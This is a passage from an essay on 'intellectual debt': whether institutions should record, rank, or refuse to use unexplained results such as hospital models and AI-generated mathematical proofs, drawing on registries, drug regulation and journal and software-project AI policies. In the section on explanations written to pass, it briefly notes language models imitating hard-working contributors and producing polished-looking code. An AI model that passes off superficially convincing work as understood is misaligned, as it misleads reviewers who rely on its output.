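A hospital that puts an old model to a new use may not notice that the model now needs an explanation. Institutions could require people to record unexplained results, rank those results in the order researchers should explain them, or refuse to use a result until somebody has explained it. If 100 unexplained results arrive each month and researchers can explain 20, a record alone leaves the backlog growing by 80 a month. Ranking doesn't slow that growth, but it directs the 20 explanations to where they prevent the most harm. Refusal immediately stops the growth in unexplained results that are in use, because only the 20 explained results enter use each month. The other 80 still accumulate, but nobody benefits from them while they are unused.

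### A balance sheet and an escrow

Zittrain's balance sheet would list where people rely on machine answers that lack a theory, so that researchers could see which debts had become dangerous and work on those. Because companies keep much of the necessary information secret, he suggests that the owner of a hidden data set or algorithm should deposit a copy with academic institutions or in escrow once its public use reaches a certain level. In escrow, a third party holds the copy and releases it on agreed conditions. He compares the proposal to patents, which inventors get in return for disclosing their technique, and to the renovation plans that city building departments make public. He doesn't say how much use should make a deposit necessary.

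An escrow would give researchers something to study, but a network's weights would be as opaque to them as to the company. The data may be more useful. For example, the misleading pattern about asthma and pneumonia was in the hospital records, so a doctor with those records could have looked for it without examining a model.

Nobody appears to have set up an escrow of this kind. Software companies use a commercial version, in which a supplier deposits its source code and the customer receives it if the supplier goes out of business. Partial balance sheets are easier to find. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. The list includes each product's name and maker, but not whether anybody can explain how the device reaches its answers.

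The closest match is Palomar, a public registry of formal proofs in mathematics. People who submit a proof have to record where the result came from, who wrote it, how they used automation, how faithfully the formal statement follows its source and whether anyone has reviewed it. They also put the statement in a short, separate file so that a mathematician can judge it without reading the proof. Palomar's organisers warn that passing the automatic checks does not establish that a theorem is important, new or peer-reviewed.

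The registry would serve as a record of intellectual debt if it also listed who can explain each proof and what relies on it. It would still be incomplete, because only a responsible author or maintainer, or someone with their approval, may submit a proof. AI-generated proofs that nobody will vouch for are probably the least likely to appear.

### What to explain first

A record of unexplained results is more useful if it helps researchers choose which to explain first. They can rank the results by multiplying the number of things that depend on a result by how much harm its failure would do to each.

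| Unexplained result | What depends on it | Cost of a failure to each | Total at stake | Months to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code that handles dates | 500 programs | £5,000 | £2,500,000 | 10 |
| Model that allocates intensive-care beds | 4 wards | £500,000 | £2,000,000 | 4 |
| Correction to predicted delivery times | 20 depots | £3,000 | £60,000 | 1 |
| Machine-checked theorem | 40 papers | £1,000 | £40,000 | 6 |
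| Recipe generator | 5,000 menus | £2 | £10,000 | 2 |

A better method is to divide the total at stake in each result by the time it takes to explain, and to start with the highest figure. This is known in scheduling as Smith's rule. By number of dependents alone, researchers would start with the recipes and leave the intensive-care beds until last. By total at stake, they would start with the date code, but that takes ten months to explain and the bed model takes only four. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any month until someone explains it. The expected loss is then £25,000 a month for the date code and £20,000 for the bed model. The expected loss before both are explained is £530,000 (25,000 × 10 + 20,000 × 14) if researchers start with the date code, and £430,000 (20,000 × 4 + 25,000 × 14) if they start with the bed model.

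The theorem should come last, since a machine-checked proof has almost no chance of failing. Mathematicians would need a different ranking, perhaps by how many other results an explanation would help them understand. They already have some of the data, since Lean Pool's *lean-pool*, a library of formal proofs, publishes a dependency graph for each project. Hospitals and software companies seldom have such a graph, and any unrecorded connection will make a component look less important than it is.

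### Refusing what nobody can explain

As a rule of thumb for AI-assisted mathematics, Tao proposes that authors publish a result only if they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it that properly credits earlier work. He would treat a proof that nobody can properly explain as "incomplete", even if a proof assistant has verified it.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which he calls an excellent starting point, is less strict. A working group convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology wrote it after a conference in Leiden, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The group wants mathematicians to disclose which automated tools they used and to remain solely responsible for the correctness of what they publish. It wants results to appear in peer-reviewed outlets, with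 press releases and blog posts only in a supporting role. It also suggests that mathematicians consider whether protecting the field's values is worth a delay in getting results.

The passage closest to Tao's rule is addressed to mathematical organisations. Their standards for results obtained with automated tools "might include requiring human descriptions of central arguments". Requiring an explanation is one of several options, along with formal verification and outside review before submission.

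Archives and publishers mostly ask authors to check their work and take responsibility for it. The Aperiodical reports that arXiv, where most mathematicians post their preprints, bans authors for a year if their submission contains incontrovertible evidence that they did not check what a language model wrote. After the ban, arXiv accepts their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. De Gruyter Brill's *AI-Policy for Authors* rejects papers generated by AI because a tool cannot take responsibility for them, and asks authors to disclose any AI they used in their research. An author could check every reference and still not understand the proof. The *Generative AI Policy* of CAUCHY, an Indonesian mathematics journal, comes closer to requiring understanding. It allows authors to use AI to improve their language and organisation, but not to replace their own mathematical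 reasoning.

Some software projects go further. The maintainers of mathlib, Lean's main library, tell contributors that they must be able to vouch for all their code and "understand all the content written by an AI". They say a contribution may otherwise have negative value, because other people have to do the real work. The *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* of web-platform-tests, a shared collection of tests for web browsers, requires one person to start each pull request, write its description, understand every change in it and be ready to discuss it. Under webpack's *Governance ai policy*, contributors to the programming tool should be able to answer questions about their work during review.

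A condition like this makes contributions wait before they are admitted. In September 2025 mathlib had just under 2,000 open pull requests, though many of them came from people working by hand. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, a post by the blogger thequantummilkman, discusses a proposal by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin to send AI-written proofs to a separate library called "merely-true". Software would check each proof and merge it without human review. Whenever mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the library's managers would delete every file that no longer compiled, and contributors could repair and restore the files they cared about. In the queue model, this deletion rule is a rule for retirement. The blogger fears that large parts of the library would regularly disappear, and would rather leave a marked gap where a proof breaks so that an AI system could try to fill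 it.

Other libraries already work without a test of human understanding. LeanFrontier accepts machine-generated proofs that pass mechanical checks and does not require a human explanation. Lean Pool, self-described as between mathlib and merely-true, relies on automatic style checks and language models' judgement. LeanFrontier's users can therefore expect the proofs to be correct, but they cannot expect, as mathlib's users can, that a person understood each AI-written addition when it went in.

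### Approving drugs without a mechanism

Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has had to provide substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug works, as well as evidence that it is safe enough for its purpose. The company does not have to explain how the drug works, but if the mechanism is unknown, FDA rules require the label to say so, as modafinil's does. These labels form a small public record of what is unexplained. The FDA can also order further studies after approval, when many more patients are taking the drug.

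Requiring a known mechanism would have kept aspirin from patients for at least 72 years, until Vane discovered how it works. Delaying a theorem usually does less damage, and explanation is much of what mathematicians want from a proof. One can therefore consistently support Tao's rule for journals and oppose a similar rule for medicines.

### Explaining before or after use

A simple comparison shows when it pays to use a result before explaining it. Let b be the benefit per month and L the number of months an explanation would take. H is the extra expected harm from using the result without an explanation during that time. C is the extra cost of explaining it later, once other things depend on it. Using the result first pays when

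bL > H + C

The next table applies this to two models, using illustrative figures. The first tells warehouse staff the order in which to collect items, and has a 5 per cent chance of making a mistake that would cost £10,000 before anyone explains the model. The second allocates intensive-care beds, and has a 1 per cent chance of a failure that would cost £20 million.

| | Warehouse model | Intensive-care model |
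|---|---|---|
| Benefit per month (b) | £2,000 | £50,000 |
| Months to explain (L) | 6 | 6 |
| Benefit of not waiting (bL) | £12,000 | £300,000 |
| Extra expected harm (H) | £500 | £200,000 |
| Extra cost of explaining later (C) | £3,000 | £150,000 |
| H + C | £3,500 | £350,000 |
| Better choice | Use it first | Explain it first |

The warehouse's decision is easy, and it would stay the same even if a £10,000 mistake were ten times as likely. The hospital's decision is close. If the chance of failure were below 0.75 per cent instead of 1 per cent, using the model first would be the better choice. The hospital is deciding whether to wait for an explanation, but without that explanation it can hardly tell those two chances apart.

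The hospital could also lower C by stopping other systems from using the model's output. Explaining the model later might then cost only an extra £20,000. H + C would be £220,000, and the hospital could use the model straight away. An organisation can therefore sometimes allow the use of an unexplained result as long as nothing else is built on it.

If harm builds up steadily at h per month, H equals hL, and the condition becomes (b − h)L > C. In the hospital's case h is about £33,000, so each month of use brings a net gain of about £17,000, and after nine months the gains cover a fixed C of £150,000. If an explanation would take longer than that, the case for using the model without one is stronger. The same reasoning, though it looks perverse, was behind selling aspirin in 1899. Drug trials in effect establish that b is larger than h.

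The reasoning fails if C grows too. Suppose new systems come to rely on the bed model every month, adding £25,000 a month to the cost of eventually explaining it. Harm and added cost then total about £58,000 a month against a benefit of £50,000, so using the model before explaining it never pays, however long an explanation takes.

The formula also adds up money gained and lost by different people. The hospital may receive most of the benefit while patients suffer the harm, so a hospital that counted only its own costs would use the model too soon.

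### Competitors who do not wait

A mathematician who waits to explain a theorem may lose the credit to someone who doesn't. According to the blog Computational Complexity, in the Navier–Stokes papers of September 2026 Lean served as a time-stamp, a way to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form people can follow. Yet the blog also reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who was in a close race, held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. It is less certain that people would wait for an explanation, which can take far longer.

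If colleagues accepted a time-stamped, registered proof as evidence of who was first, its author could take a year to explain it without losing credit. Tao argues that mathematicians should give less weight to being first and more to exposition and refereeing. Prize committees must also decide how much weight to give each. According to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, says that the institute's rules date from a "pre-AI era" and that it has not decided whether to award the Riemann prize.

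Journals and prizes, however, control who gets credit for a result, not who uses it. Pintz was already drawing conclusions from the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had reviewed the whole proof. A drug regulator has more power because it can keep a product off the market, and competitors cannot lawfully skip the trials. A hospital or software company that refuses unexplained models on its own cannot stop its rivals from using them. It may still gain if unexplained failures are expensive enough, but if they are rare, it will lose business in the meantime.

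### Explanations written to pass

People can also satisfy a rule without understanding anything. The maintainers of Linebender, a group of open-source graphics projects, observe that language models are good at imitating contributors who have worked hard. Reviewers then feel obliged to give careful feedback on something that took its sender very little effort. In Commelin and Paris (2026), an online discussion about mathlib, Commelin likewise says that AI systems produce Lean code that looks useful and polished, so other projects should test it in real use before mathlib adopts it.

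A company can do much the same with an entire release. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, credits OpenAI with publishing its ten August results in good order and not claiming human authorship, in line with the Leiden Declaration. But the manuscripts name nobody a reader could ask about the arguments. Collas concludes that OpenAI followed the wording of the standard but did not fulfill its purpose, which was to give the field people to work with in building on the results.

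Tao warned in a February 2026 post that a Lean certificate can be worthless if an AI system wrote it without an expert's supervision, because the formal statement may be wrong.

Live questions are harder to satisfy than a written requirement, because a speaker who has memorised an AI-written talk cannot prepare for all of them. For the same reason, the maintainers of LLVM, a large project that makes tools for building compilers, have a policy that asks new contributors to start with small changes they can fully understand and not to pass reviewers' feedback to a language model.

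Talks take up experts' time, though less than reading does. An hour's talk on each of the 372 families in OpenAI's October release, with three experts at each talk, would have taken 1,116 expert-hours, or about 11 hours each for a hundred experts. The speakers would have had to do most of the work of understanding the results beforehand, and for many families there was probably nobody to give the talk.

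### Useful results held back

The October release is also the best argument against applying Tao's rule too widely. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human who had produced one of the released proofs would have received an instant Fields Medal. If OpenAI had kept its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis secret until somebody could give an expert talk on it, Radziwiłł could not have condensed the argument to half a page. Under the same rule, the full Riemann proof would have stayed secret too, because Alpöge could not explain all of it, and the people who wrote the first readable accounts would not have had the code they needed.

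Tao's rule makes the most sense if it governs what journals accept and leaves authors free to release proofs elsewhere. He seems to allow for this, since he lists Palomar among the new projects he finds useful. Mathematicians can then study an unexplained proof, or use it as an explicit assumption, before a journal treats it as a finished contribution.

A hospital can test a model by having it make recommendations that doctors don't see, then comparing them with what the doctors decide. The hospital gives up the model's benefit during the trial, but the model puts no patient at risk and researchers get real cases to explain. They still can't learn from the trial what will happen once doctors start to follow the model's advice.
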